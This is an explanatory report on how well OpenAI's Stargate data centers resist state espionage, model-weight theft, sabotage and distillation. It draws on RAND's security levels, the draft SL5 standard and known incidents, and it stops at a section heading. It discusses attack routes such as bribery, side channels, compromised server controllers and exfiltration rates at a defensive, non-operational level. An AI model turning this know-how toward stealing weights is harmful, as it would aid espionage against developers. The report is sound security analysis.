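# Security of Stargate data centers against state espionage and model theft

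## The Stargate sites and what a foreign state could take from them

Stargate is OpenAI's name for the large data centers where it trains and runs the AI models behind ChatGPT. Most of the sites are in the United States, and a related one is in Abu Dhabi. They hold advanced chips, whose export to China the US government restricts, and frontier models, which are about as capable as the best that exist at the time. Security researchers, former officials and the companies disagree about whether the sites can protect the chips or the models from a state with a capable intelligence service. They usually have China in mind.

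### Who owns, builds and runs the sites

The legal entity, Stargate LLC, is a joint venture of OpenAI, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, the cloud and software company Oracle, and MGX, an investment firm owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. President Trump announced it at the White House on January 21, 2025. According to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025), the partners planned to invest $100 billion at first and another $400 billion over four years, some of it borrowed, with SoftBank responsible for raising the debt. Mascarenhas and Efrati's *OpenAI, SoftBank Each Commit $19 Billion to Stargate Data Center Venture* reported that OpenAI and SoftBank would each commit $19 billion. That gave each of them about 40%, with Oracle and MGX putting in around $7 billion apiece. A foreign government's fund therefore has a minority stake in the venture, but that stake does not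 by itself give it physical access to the servers.

By early 2026, according to The Information, the joint venture had stalled and had no staff. OpenAI was already using the name more broadly. In *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025), it called Stargate its "overarching AI infrastructure platform" and included its partnerships with Oracle, SoftBank and the cloud company CoreWeave, along with some of Microsoft's cloud services. In practice, a "Stargate site" is now a big data center whose capacity OpenAI has contracted for, and there is no Stargate security department responsible for all of them.

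Several companies share the work at the first site, in Abilene, Texas. The developer Crusoe, with the investors Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, constructs the buildings and leases them to Oracle. Oracle began delivering racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips in June 2025 and operates the computing. OpenAI uses the site, and by July it was running early training and inference (running a trained model to get answers from it) there. Under such leases, the developer is usually responsible for the fence, power and cooling, Oracle for the servers and the technicians who replace parts, and OpenAI for its own software, accounts and models. A bribed technician at Abilene would therefore probably work for another company, though OpenAI would bear the loss. OpenAI has to secure by contract much of what it could simply order in its own building.

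NVIDIA calls theft by the infrastructure owner the biggest risk to a company that puts its model on someone else's machines. NVIDIA sells protection against such theft, so it has a commercial interest in ranking the risk first. Still, someone with physical access to the hardware has an advantage over a remote hacker.

The split also differs from site to site. In New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, an entry in the data center directory of the research group Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers* reports that under OpenAI's arrangement with SB Energy, SoftBank's energy and data center developer, SoftBank builds and owns the project while OpenAI controls the design, including the rack configurations. At SB Energy's campus in Portsmouth, Ohio, Nvidia secures the capacity to host its own hardware and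 OpenAI is the tenant, according to Nvidia's announcement, *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*.

The list of sites keeps growing. In September 2025 SoftBank (2025), jointly with OpenAI and Oracle, announced five sites beyond Abilene: Shackelford County and Milam County in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, Lordstown in Ohio, and one in the Midwest. In a letter to the White House that October, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, placed the last of these in Wisconsin. Together with projects at CoreWeave, the six came to nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity. Reports from the second half of 2026 show how far the plans have moved:

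- OpenAI leased a single 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy in August, as reported by Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*. That one lease equals the 10 gigawatts that the partners had set in January 2025 as the goal for all of Stargate.
- The New Mexico site was under construction in September. Epoch AI projects that by the end of 2028 it will have the computing power of about 5.1 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that serves as a unit of measure.
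- In Shackelford County, Vantage Data Centers is building a campus called Stargate Frontier for OpenAI. Texas permitted a 2,582-megawatt gas plant for it in November, according to Thomas (2026), in the *Cleanview Newsletter*. An earlier permit for 709 megawatts covered less than half of what the campus needs, which puts the need above 1.4 gigawatts.

Most of these numbers are plans or projections, and leased capacity may not yet be powering chips. The locations are public. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* plots 96 of the world's largest AI sites from Epoch AI's data, 76 of them operating.

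### Why the weights have to be in the building

The most valuable things at such a site are the files that hold a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) explains that the weights embody the algorithms, data and computing power that went into them.

OpenAI compares model weights to the root keys that underpin trust in websites and to cryptocurrency "cold wallets". Owners can keep both of those offline, but weights are of little use offline. To answer a user's question, a machine connected to the outside world has to load decrypted weights into its chips. During training, the chips repeatedly rewrite the weights, and researchers need access to the machines. Attackers can therefore probe the public-facing system that serves a model or try to steal the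 credentials of researchers training one. The Abilene site both serves and trains models, so attackers could try either route there.

A stolen copy is cheap to run because the developer has already paid for the training. The thief needs only enough chips to hold the weights in memory and run the model. OpenAI does not publish the size of its models, but one with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would be a one-terabyte file that fits on an ordinary drive. Thirteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold it, so two standard eight-chip servers would run it. OpenAI also could not monitor how the thief used the copy or cut off access by banning an account.

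Two servers would be enough for a weapons laboratory or a hacking unit, but a state would need a large fleet of chips to serve a whole country's users. The stolen copy also stays as it was on the day of the theft, while the developer builds newer models.

### What guarding a data center can prevent

Site security bears most directly on the theft of model weights. Exfiltration, meaning copying data out of a system without permission, has to begin somewhere the weights are held, and a data center is only one such place. Even perfect guards at Abilene would leave other routes open. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes research systems on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and an attacker could also get in through an employee with the right permissions at any office.

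Distillation copies a model's abilities without access to the data center or the weights. The attacker opens accounts like any customer, collects the model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a September 30, 2026, post on disrupting a coordinated campaign of this kind. Fences and encrypted chips don't prevent distillation, because the attacker gets the answers through the service OpenAI provides to customers.

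Research ideas are even harder to protect by securing a data center. OpenAI uses the term "algorithmic secrets" for the methods that go into developing a frontier model. Some of them are in code on the training machines, where site security matters, but engineers also know them and discuss them in meetings. Recent defenses therefore cover staff and offices too. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, an account of Financial Times reporting, Constantin (2026) writes that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. The article also mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room. OpenAI's rival Anthropic has warned investors about job applicants with false identities. For a state with plenty of its own chips, the ideas might be worth more than the weights, because it could use them to train the next model as well.

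A foreign state could take the chips or just use them. Chip diversion means moving export-controlled chips to a user or country that the licence does not allow. Guards and inventories can stop people from removing racks from a building in Texas, but they cannot stop a shipment from being diverted before it arrives. Chips are misused when a barred customer rents computing time under another name, and the defense is to check who the customers are. Both problems are a greater concern at sites abroad, including Stargate UAE, than at American sites that serve OpenAI.

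A hostile state might also settle for sabotaging the work. It could wreck the cooling or, less visibly, corrupt a training run so that the model comes out flawed. Site security can catch an intruder or a disloyal worker, but it does not protect the power lines, the pipelines or the factories that make the parts. Stargate Frontier is to run on 620 gas engines, and yet another company, VoltaGrid, holds the permit for them.

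### What the companies say about their own security

OpenAI's fullest public plan for protecting weights dates from May 2024, eight months before the White House announcement. It has six parts:

1. Trusted computing for AI chips. Each chip proves its identity cryptographically, and the weights stay encrypted until they are on it. Ideally only chips belonging to authorized parties could decrypt them.
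2. Isolation of networks and tenants. The most sensitive systems work cut off from the internet, and the cloud provider's own engineers and technicians cannot get at the weights. OpenAI was wary of promising an air gap, the separation of a network from every outside network, and called the term "underspecified" for services that have to connect to users.
3. Physical and operational security. Here OpenAI listed fortification, round-the-clock monitoring, two-person rules and a ban on carrying storage devices in or out. It also wanted research on remote "kill switches" that would isolate a data center or wipe its data.
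4. Audits against standards written for AI systems.
5. AI for cyber defense, for instance models that sift security logs too large for human analysts.
6. Resilience and research, which means overlapping controls, on the assumption that any single one will fail.

This was a research program, and OpenAI presented it as one, writing of the first item that "success is far from given". The hardware has since improved. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Rubin systems, the generation after Abilene's first GB200s, have encryption across a whole rack. It also cites a survey in which 18% of organizations already had such "confidential computing" in production and 57% were piloting it. This doesn't show whether OpenAI's weights at Abilene have this protection.

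A month after the six measures, OpenAI described the protections its research systems already had. Access to stored weights needed approval from several people and expired after a set time. Outgoing traffic could reach only a short list of approved destinations. An outside consultancy had tested the systems by trying to break in. But this description concerned the Azure systems, and OpenAI added that research sometimes makes exceptions necessary.

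OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) contains the most direct statement about Stargate. OpenAI wrote that it works with its partners to adopt "zero-trust architectures", which check every request regardless of where it comes from, and "hardware-backed security solutions". It promised access controls, monitoring, cryptographic protection and attention to supply chains, and said that the firm SpecterOps simulates attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. It did not say which partner is responsible for which measures at each site. Oracle's racks fill the Abilene site, but the closest OpenAI's posts come to a commitment covering Oracle is the phrase about working with partners. Two months later, OpenAI told prospective partner countries that nobody would gain access to its information systems or models without its direct approval. That is a strong promise if it covers the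 technicians who service the racks, but the wording doesn't make clear whether it does.

The current official text is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which the company wrote to meet California and EU law. For unreleased weights, it lists encryption "at rest and in transit", approval by several people, detailed logs, and access controls and inspections at the hosting sites. It does not list encryption in use, while the weights are in a chip's memory, which the first of the 2024 measures was meant to provide. The list is non-exhaustive, according to OpenAI, so the company may encrypt weights in use anyway.

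The framework names no Stargate site and claims no level on the five-step scale that the research institute RAND devised for protecting model weights. OpenAI's July 2025 post on Stargate names Abilene but gives no security level for the site and points to no published audit of it. The March 2025 post on security gives neither for any site. OpenAI does report that its security program is certified under ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security, and has undergone SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside auditor checks that a company's stated controls worked over a period. Both are outside checks, but neither measures whether a building could withstand a foreign intelligence service. The published rating of OpenAI on RAND's scale comes from two unnamed people who told the Financial Times that the company is at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly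 Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). That rating also applies to the company and not to any one site.

In his letter, Lehane proposed a "Classified Stargate", a set of accredited data centers for secret government work. This suggests that OpenAI thinks of government accreditation as something for separate buildings. The proposal is not an admission that the commercial sites are insecure, since his stated reason was a shortage of chips in the government's classified clouds.

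A company's account of its own security is decent evidence of what it thinks the threats are and what customers and regulators can later hold it to, but weak evidence that a control works or covers a building where another firm employs the technicians. The absence of a control from the account doesn't prove much either, because a sensible defender keeps some things secret, and OpenAI says it withholds the details of how it detects intruders. Outsiders could have learned more from the 2024 break-in test, but OpenAI's post omits the consultancy's name and findings.

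## Expert estimates: RAND's five security levels and the draft SL5 standard

Two unnamed people have placed OpenAI at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. What that rating means depends on how RAND set the levels. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) aims to describe what it would take to keep weights from attackers of different strengths. It draws on published cases of real attacks, but its ratings and recommendations rely mainly on interviews with 32 experts (31 according to its conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, four more had worked at such companies, six came from government national security work, six came from the security industry, and two specialized in insider threats.

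### How RAND built the scale

The team first sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by their people, time, money and existing access. It then listed 38 ways of getting at model weights, in nine groups that range from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It included a method if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented on the method thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases.

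The experts then scored how feasible each method was for each category of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and a 5 means more than 80%. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Getting an agent hired scores 1 for OC1 through OC3, 3 for OC4, and 5 for OC5.

The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, come from these scores. Each level is meant to stop the attacker category with the same number, and includes everything in the levels below it. The team assigned each security measure to the level of the weakest attacker category that scored above 1 on the attack the measure counters. By that rule, defenses against bribery start at SL3 and defenses against planted job applicants at SL4. The team then revised the lists over several rounds with the experts, so the final levels also reflect a good deal of judgment.

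| Attacker | Size of one operation | Level | Main measures the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates, basic encryption |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | Weights only on servers, guarded buildings, logs of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
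| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | SL3 | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, approval by several people, an insider-threat program, sweeps for hidden devices |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, help from the state | SL4 | Encryption of weights in use, hardware limits on output, no personal devices near the machines, vetting of investors |
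| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | A fully isolated network, protection against side-channel attacks, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers |

A side-channel attack infers secrets from a machine's power use, radio emissions or timing. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

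Two SL4 measures are relevant to Stargate today. One is encrypting weights while a chip is using them, which OpenAI's 2026 list of protections does not include. The other is vetting investors, which is relevant because a foreign government's fund is a part owner of the Stargate joint venture.

RAND's definitions are more tentative at the top of the scale. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its own. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues thought SL5 was not yet possible because some of the technology did not exist, and they suggested that developing and installing it might take about five years.

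### How reliable the scores are

For these scores, RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with SL1 protection, so the 5 for bribery describes what a top state could do to a weakly defended company. An attack also counted as a success if it brought the thief one useful step closer to the weights. Both choices make the scores higher than the chance of an actual theft from a well-guarded site, so they aren't forecasts for a place like Abilene.

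However, each score covers a single operation, and a state can try again. RAND would give its lowest score to an attack with a 20% chance of success, but five independent attempts would have about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once.

The experts agreed fairly well about OC1 to OC3 and about the first two security levels. They disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5, the categories that matter for China. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could ever do much to hinder an OC5 operation. Opinions also varied more about spies, break-ins, suppliers and side channels than about ordinary hacking.

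Many of the national security experts told RAND that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. This is a reason to interview them, but it also means that readers can't check what they say. Most of the experts also commented on fewer than half of the 38 methods, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. The published numbers are therefore a rough center of opinion. A 1 for criminals next to a 5 for states probably reflects a real difference, but a 4 next to a 5 may not.

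There is a good argument that nothing can stop a determined state, but security can still make a theft expensive. A chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, people have to maintain the chip, and an attacker with a billion dollars and several years needs only one bad supplier or one technician in debt. RAND partly concedes this in its wording for SL5. By RAND's definitions, though, the top states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year and only a handful at OC5. If only an OC5 operation can steal a site's weights, the state has to choose between that site and its other targets.

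Estimates of the companies' current security levels are even less firm than the scale. In a May 2025 talk, *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4 and some were much lower. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which works with the laboratories, so she is better placed than most to guess. She said that none of this was public, and she cited no audit. Her guess roughly matches what the two unnamed people said about OpenAI, though neither estimate concerns a particular building.

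### What SL5 would require at a Stargate site

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025, is working out what RAND's top security level would involve in practice. RAND did not intend its levels to serve as a standard, but the Task Force is turning SL5 into one. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, is the first draft. It is a supplement to the US government's main catalog of security controls and covers only the measures that take years to prepare. The acknowledgments list OpenAI's chief information security officer and several Anthropic staff, although being listed does not imply endorsement.

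The draft has no official force so far. The US standards agency NIST (2026) scheduled Thiergart's talk about it for a July workshop, along with a talk on a RAND standard for SL3. NIST's own *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) was also still a draft that month.

The attacker in the Task Force's draft is RAND's OC5, with around 1,000 experts, years of work and up to $1 billion. The draft's main case is a laboratory whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. It aims to protect the weights of such models, the research behind them, the data going in and the answers coming out. It also aims to prevent sabotage, which RAND's 2024 report left aside.

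**Networks.** All protected work would happen on an air-gapped network. Inside it, the weights would be kept in "weight enclaves", isolated zones where systems may handle them directly. Only tested and cryptographically signed code could run there, and nobody could develop code interactively. Hardware would limit how much data could leave an enclave per second.

No part of the network would be open to the public, so OpenAI could not serve ChatGPT from it. OpenAI uses Abilene both to train models and to serve them to users, and would have to separate the two jobs or move one elsewhere. The models it served to the public would then have less protection than the ones it kept inside the network.

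**Buildings.** Every system that can reach protected information would have to be in a space built to ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold classified information. Such a space is soundproofed, normally has no windows, and has walls, floor and ceiling that form an unbroken barrier. Shielding blocks radio signals, and filtered power keeps anyone from working out the machines' activity from the power lines. People enter one at a time through pairs of interlocking doors, and wireless devices are banned.

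The racks in an enclave would need their own shielding that cuts the power of escaping signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth. At a Stargate campus, this would apply to halls that draw hundreds of megawatts, and every pipe and cable would have to pass through the wall without breaking the shielding. The authors think ICD 705 may itself need an update for AI data centers.

Under the draft standard, a company's own security chief would certify the building, which departs from government practice. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives any real assurance compared with government accreditation.

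**Chips.** The AI chips would have to keep their memory closed to the rest of the server, even if an attacker controlled that server. They would also have to encrypt the data passing between them and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that Oracle began installing at Abilene in 2025, fall short because they depend on a protected area in the server's ordinary processor, and the makers of commercial chips do not promise protection against physical attacks. Even a well-protected chip might leak if someone combined several permitted operations into a forbidden one, and the paper offers only partial solutions to that.

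**Staff.** Employees would fall into five sensitivity levels. All would fill in a long disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances, and those at the top two levels would also be interviewed, along with their references. Only people at the highest level could enter the protected halls without an escort, and two authorized people would have to be present at all times. An Oracle technician replacing a failed part would need to be at that level or have a constant escort. A private company can't see what intelligence agencies know about an applicant, and the draft standard acknowledges that vetting this strict may need the government's help.

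### How fast the weights could leave

The limit on outgoing data is supposed to hold even if every other defense fails. A thief who has broken the encryption and bribed the guards still has to send the file out through a low-bandwidth connection.

At two bytes per weight, the trillion-weight model in the earlier example would fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it out would take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, or about 185 days at 1 megabit per second. A thief could first shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, which would somewhat reduce the model's quality. At a quarter of the original size, the 185 days would fall to about 46.

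A limit of 1 megabit per second would not by itself stop an OC5 operation, which lasts years, but would mainly give defenders time to notice it. A thief who used the whole connection for weeks would crowd out legitimate traffic, and somebody would probably ask why. A more patient thief might avoid notice by keeping the theft to a tenth of the traffic, but then even the shrunken file would take about 15 months to steal.

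The same connection carries roughly 20,000 words of plain text a second, as much as 5,000 people can read at a normal pace. That is plenty for a research team but far too little to serve ChatGPT's users.

The draft's network protection section gives no comparable figure. Thiergart and colleagues want each organization to set its limit so that stealing the weights would take unacceptably long, given the model's size and the expected attacker. They list the actual thresholds as an open question. They also assume that the model is much larger than the outputs its users need, and call for other controls where it isn't. To save bandwidth, they suggest summarizing results inside the enclave or removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves.

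In 2024, RAND's experts disagreed about limiting output. Some thought it was extremely useful and would cause little disruption, while others said it was ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work. The Task Force has in effect sided with the first group, at least for systems that don't serve the public.

### Why the planning has to start early

The Task Force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Most of the work would have to come before that decision. Chip designers have to build in the security features before they finalize a design for manufacture, so customers can't wait until the chips are on sale to ask for them. Shielding and continuous barriers are much easier to put into a new building than an existing one. A vetting program also needs time to hire investigators and process staff.

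Several Stargate sites are under construction, so some of these choices are already being made, whether or not anyone at OpenAI is considering SL5. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page of the Institute for Security and Technology, which houses the effort, SL5 is unlikely on the current path to arrive before AI systems can automate AI research.

Training one model across several sites would also be difficult. Each weight enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another. Anything too big for the outgoing limit must travel on encrypted drives. Sites that train a model together normally exchange weight updates repeatedly, and each full update can be about as large as the model. In the 2-terabyte example, a single exchange at 1 megabit per second would take half a year.

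The draft SL5 standard says that training across sites may prove infeasible under this rule. It suggests that each site could do reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) separately, with updates carried between sites by hand once a day. It also leaves open whether encrypted long-distance links could be made safe enough. The answer matters a lot for the original plan of six Stargate sites in four states. It would matter less for a single huge campus, such as the 10-gigawatt one that OpenAI leased in August 2026, as long as the campus counts as one facility.

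### A secure site for running finished models

In her 2025 talk, Thiergart asked whether a laboratory could run models for users at SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) gives a partial yes. It describes a purpose-built SL5 facility that only runs trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that each critical component does exactly what its specification requires.

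RAND's researchers think such a facility could be built today with proven technology. The new design is for a much narrower job, with limited connections, fixed software and very little physical access, so their view does not reverse the 2024 verdict on SL5. They recommend the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accept that its restrictions make it unsuitable for general use. A company that updates its models every few weeks and serves hundreds of millions of people could not simply move into such a facility. Their claim that it can be built rests on engineering analysis, not a working site, and they propose detailed design and prototyping as the next step.

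### The cost to research, and the ideas that escape anyway

Much of the resistance to SL5 comes from concern that it would slow AI companies down. Thiergart herself said that the extreme compartmentalization of secret government programs, where people know only their own part of the work, would prohibitively reduce the companies' productivity. She considered US security clearances too slow for the industry, and noted that many of its technical staff are not US citizens. She also did not expect the best engineers to move to the desert to be near the machines. She proposed adapting government methods where possible and inventing new ones elsewhere, which the draft attempts with its private vetting scheme and protected remote offices.

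RAND has since found that protecting research ideas would be more disruptive still. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied the 2024 method to the techniques and know-how behind the models. They consulted 20 experts, half of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and identified 44 ways ideas can leak. The panel was smaller than in 2024 and the scores are no easier to check, but the main finding, that ideas are harder to contain than weights, depends little on the scores. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to give away in a casual conversation, which a limit on outgoing data can't prevent.

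Brass-Gershovich and colleagues show how much such ideas matter by citing research on language models, which found that from 2012 to 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A thief would still need good engineers and enough computing power to use a stolen method.

Their top level of protection for ideas includes on-site living quarters, a ban on remote work, and restrictions on travel. No researcher could belong to more than one of the most sensitive projects, although AI research often depends on combining ideas from several. The experts mostly agreed that such measures would be very costly and that strong protection against states would require them, but they disagreed about whether the ideas were worth it.

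## Inspections, interviews and known attacks: the case for government-grade security

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, April 2025) describes an inspection of a real data center, whereas RAND's experts scored attacks on an imaginary company. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who run the consulting firm Gladstone AI, toured the data center in November 2024 with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals, who examined it as attackers would. The report also draws on interviews with more than 100 people, including AI researchers and executives, former state hackers, and people who design and build data centers.

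The site housed AI clusters for one of the giant cloud companies. The brothers did not name it or identify it as a Stargate site. Abilene was still under construction at the time.

### What the visitors found

Their best-known finding is that sabotage costing $20,000 to $30,000 could idle a $2 billion data center for six months or more. They withheld the target component and the method, but wrote that simple add-ons would block the cheapest versions of the attack and that a fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. One former operator estimated that a strike on the component would cost less than $20,000 if the attacker already had the necessary parts. The site's head of security thought that getting the facility running again would take at least six months, and perhaps a year.

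The cost of the attack is one practitioner's guess, since nobody tried it. The estimated repair time is more reliable because it came from someone responsible for the site, and buyers already wait years for many of the parts.

Sabotage can also lead to theft. If a developer racing against China lost its secure site, it would have to stop work or move to a building with weaker defenses, where the model weights would be easier to steal. RAND's 2024 scale doesn't cover sabotage, so a site could score well on it and still face this risk.

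Data center operators told Harris and Harris that some replacement parts have no supplier outside China. China could therefore tamper with a part before shipping it, or delay a replacement after an attack. Harris and Harris also write that most transformer substations contain Chinese components that could serve as back doors. To support the claim that someone has installed such back doors, they link to a Christian Broadcasting Network story, which is weak evidence for such a serious allegation.

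They were also worried about baseboard management controllers, small chips that track temperature, power and memory errors on a server's main board. These chips keep running when the server is off, and they can read the firmware, the built-in code that starts the machine. An attacker who controls one is working below the operating system and most of its defenses. The authors expect Chinese intelligence to target ASPEED, the Taiwanese company that makes about 70% of these chips, but they present no evidence that it has succeeded. In servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation at Abilene, the controller is a separate module, which should make it easier to replace.

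Harris and Harris also watched a live demonstration in which hackers worked out the architecture of a small AI model from its hardware's power consumption. A model's architecture is its layout, and it contains far less information than the weights. They think it plausible that some states could steal weights directly through side channels, but they redacted their reasons.

### The claim that Stargate has the same weaknesses

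Perrigo's TIME article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports that the Harris brothers believe the most advanced data centers then under construction, including Stargate, are probably vulnerable to the same attacks. Edouard Harris warned that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" that nobody can retrofit to the necessary level of security.

They also told TIME about two attacks that national security officials and data center operators had described to them. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from an AI data center belonging to a top American technology company. In the other, attackers tried and failed to take out a single component whose loss would have shut a similar site for months. TIME did not name the companies, date the attacks or say who was responsible. The first attack would be the closest known precedent for a theft at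 a Stargate site, but "intellectual property" could mean model weights, code or building plans.

The brothers inferred the weakness at Stargate from other data centers, before Abilene had any racks. The inference is fairly good for transformers and cooling equipment, which all large data centers need and which are hard to replace. It is much weaker for guards, staff vetting and encryption, because the brothers found that security practices vary widely between operators.

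The TIME article contains no answer from OpenAI about the Stargate buildings. The company's reply addressed a former OpenAI researcher's claims about two flaws in its systems. He had told the authors that one flaw gave access to the weights of OpenAI's most valuable model, that the other would have let any employee copy weights out undetected, and that both went unfixed for months. A spokesperson told TIME that it was "not entirely clear what these claims refer to" and that they "appear outdated".

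Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that criminal gangs had already gained access to Nvidia's intellectual property by hacking, and that China's intelligence services are far more capable than those gangs. He saw a "bad offense / defense mismatch" between Chinese attackers and American AI companies. This supports the authors' general picture, but Allen did not vouch for the $20,000 attack or say anything specific about Stargate.

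Almost all of the brothers' sources are anonymous, and they blacked out the details an outside engineer would need to check the findings. They had good reasons for both choices, but readers still have to take a lot on trust. Gladstone also advises the US government on AI security, and the brothers repeatedly offer officials further briefings, so they benefit commercially from alarm.

I trust people's descriptions of their own sites more than sweeping claims, such as the one that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory.

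They also reported that, according to insiders, states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. As public evidence for these fears, they cited phishing emails to OpenAI staff, the theft of trade secrets from Google, and a stolen Microsoft key that gave Chinese hackers access to cloud data, though none of these is known to have involved the theft of weights.

### What thieves are known to have taken

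In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the hacker took details about the company's technology from an employee forum, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI judged that the hacker had no connection to a foreign government and did not notify the authorities, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. No model weights are known to have left the company, and stronger data center security would not have protected the forum.

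Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded over 2,000 pages of confidential files from Google's network to his personal cloud account from May 2022 to April 2023, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centers use to train large models, and prosecutors said they included chip blueprints. Model weights do not appear in the reported charges. Tighter limits on access and closer monitoring of uploads might have stopped him, but guards and shielding at a data center would not have.

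A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft counts stand, and Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The case is therefore not proven state espionage, but it is still a bad sign for the defenders, because a theft the judge called "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*) went on for almost a year.

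A listening device turned up in an OpenAI meeting room on September 30, 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer in October. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that, according to the criminal complaint, a newly installed camera had filmed him checking behind the television. The complaint does not explain why he wanted the recordings, so it is unclear whether any state was involved. OpenAI says it has no indication that he took weights, source code or customer data. The useful defense here was a search of the office, which data center security cannot replace.

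On September 8, 2026, about three weeks before the bug turned up, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA gave their most detailed warning about distillation. They accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of using it to copy the abilities of American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the companies spread millions of requests across many accounts, cloud providers and resellers to avoid detection. Moonshot alone allegedly drew on 18 American models. The agencies thought Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice without directing it.

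Distillation doesn't require stealing weights or breaking into the data center, so developers have to catch it by checking accounts and looking for suspicious patterns of use. This is difficult because distillation is also an ordinary technique. Google makes its small Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, as the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a Senate committee, and academics often distill commercial models for research.

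Stronger data center security would have prevented none of these four cases. They are a good argument for securing offices, staff and customer accounts, but weak evidence that the weights are safe. As RAND's experts pointed out, many advanced state attacks stay secret, and a successful theft of weights could easily be one of them.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang argue in *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026) that an attempted intelligence operation does not prove that anyone stole technology or that export controls failed. They say each of these problems needs its own evidence and remedy. They wrote the paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology after reports that a suspected Chinese operative had targeted Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia's board says it has no reason to believe that company secrets leaked, and China denies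 the allegations. By Hannas and Chang's reasoning, a bug in a San Francisco office is weak evidence that a server hall in Texas needs shielding.

### Who wants government-grade security

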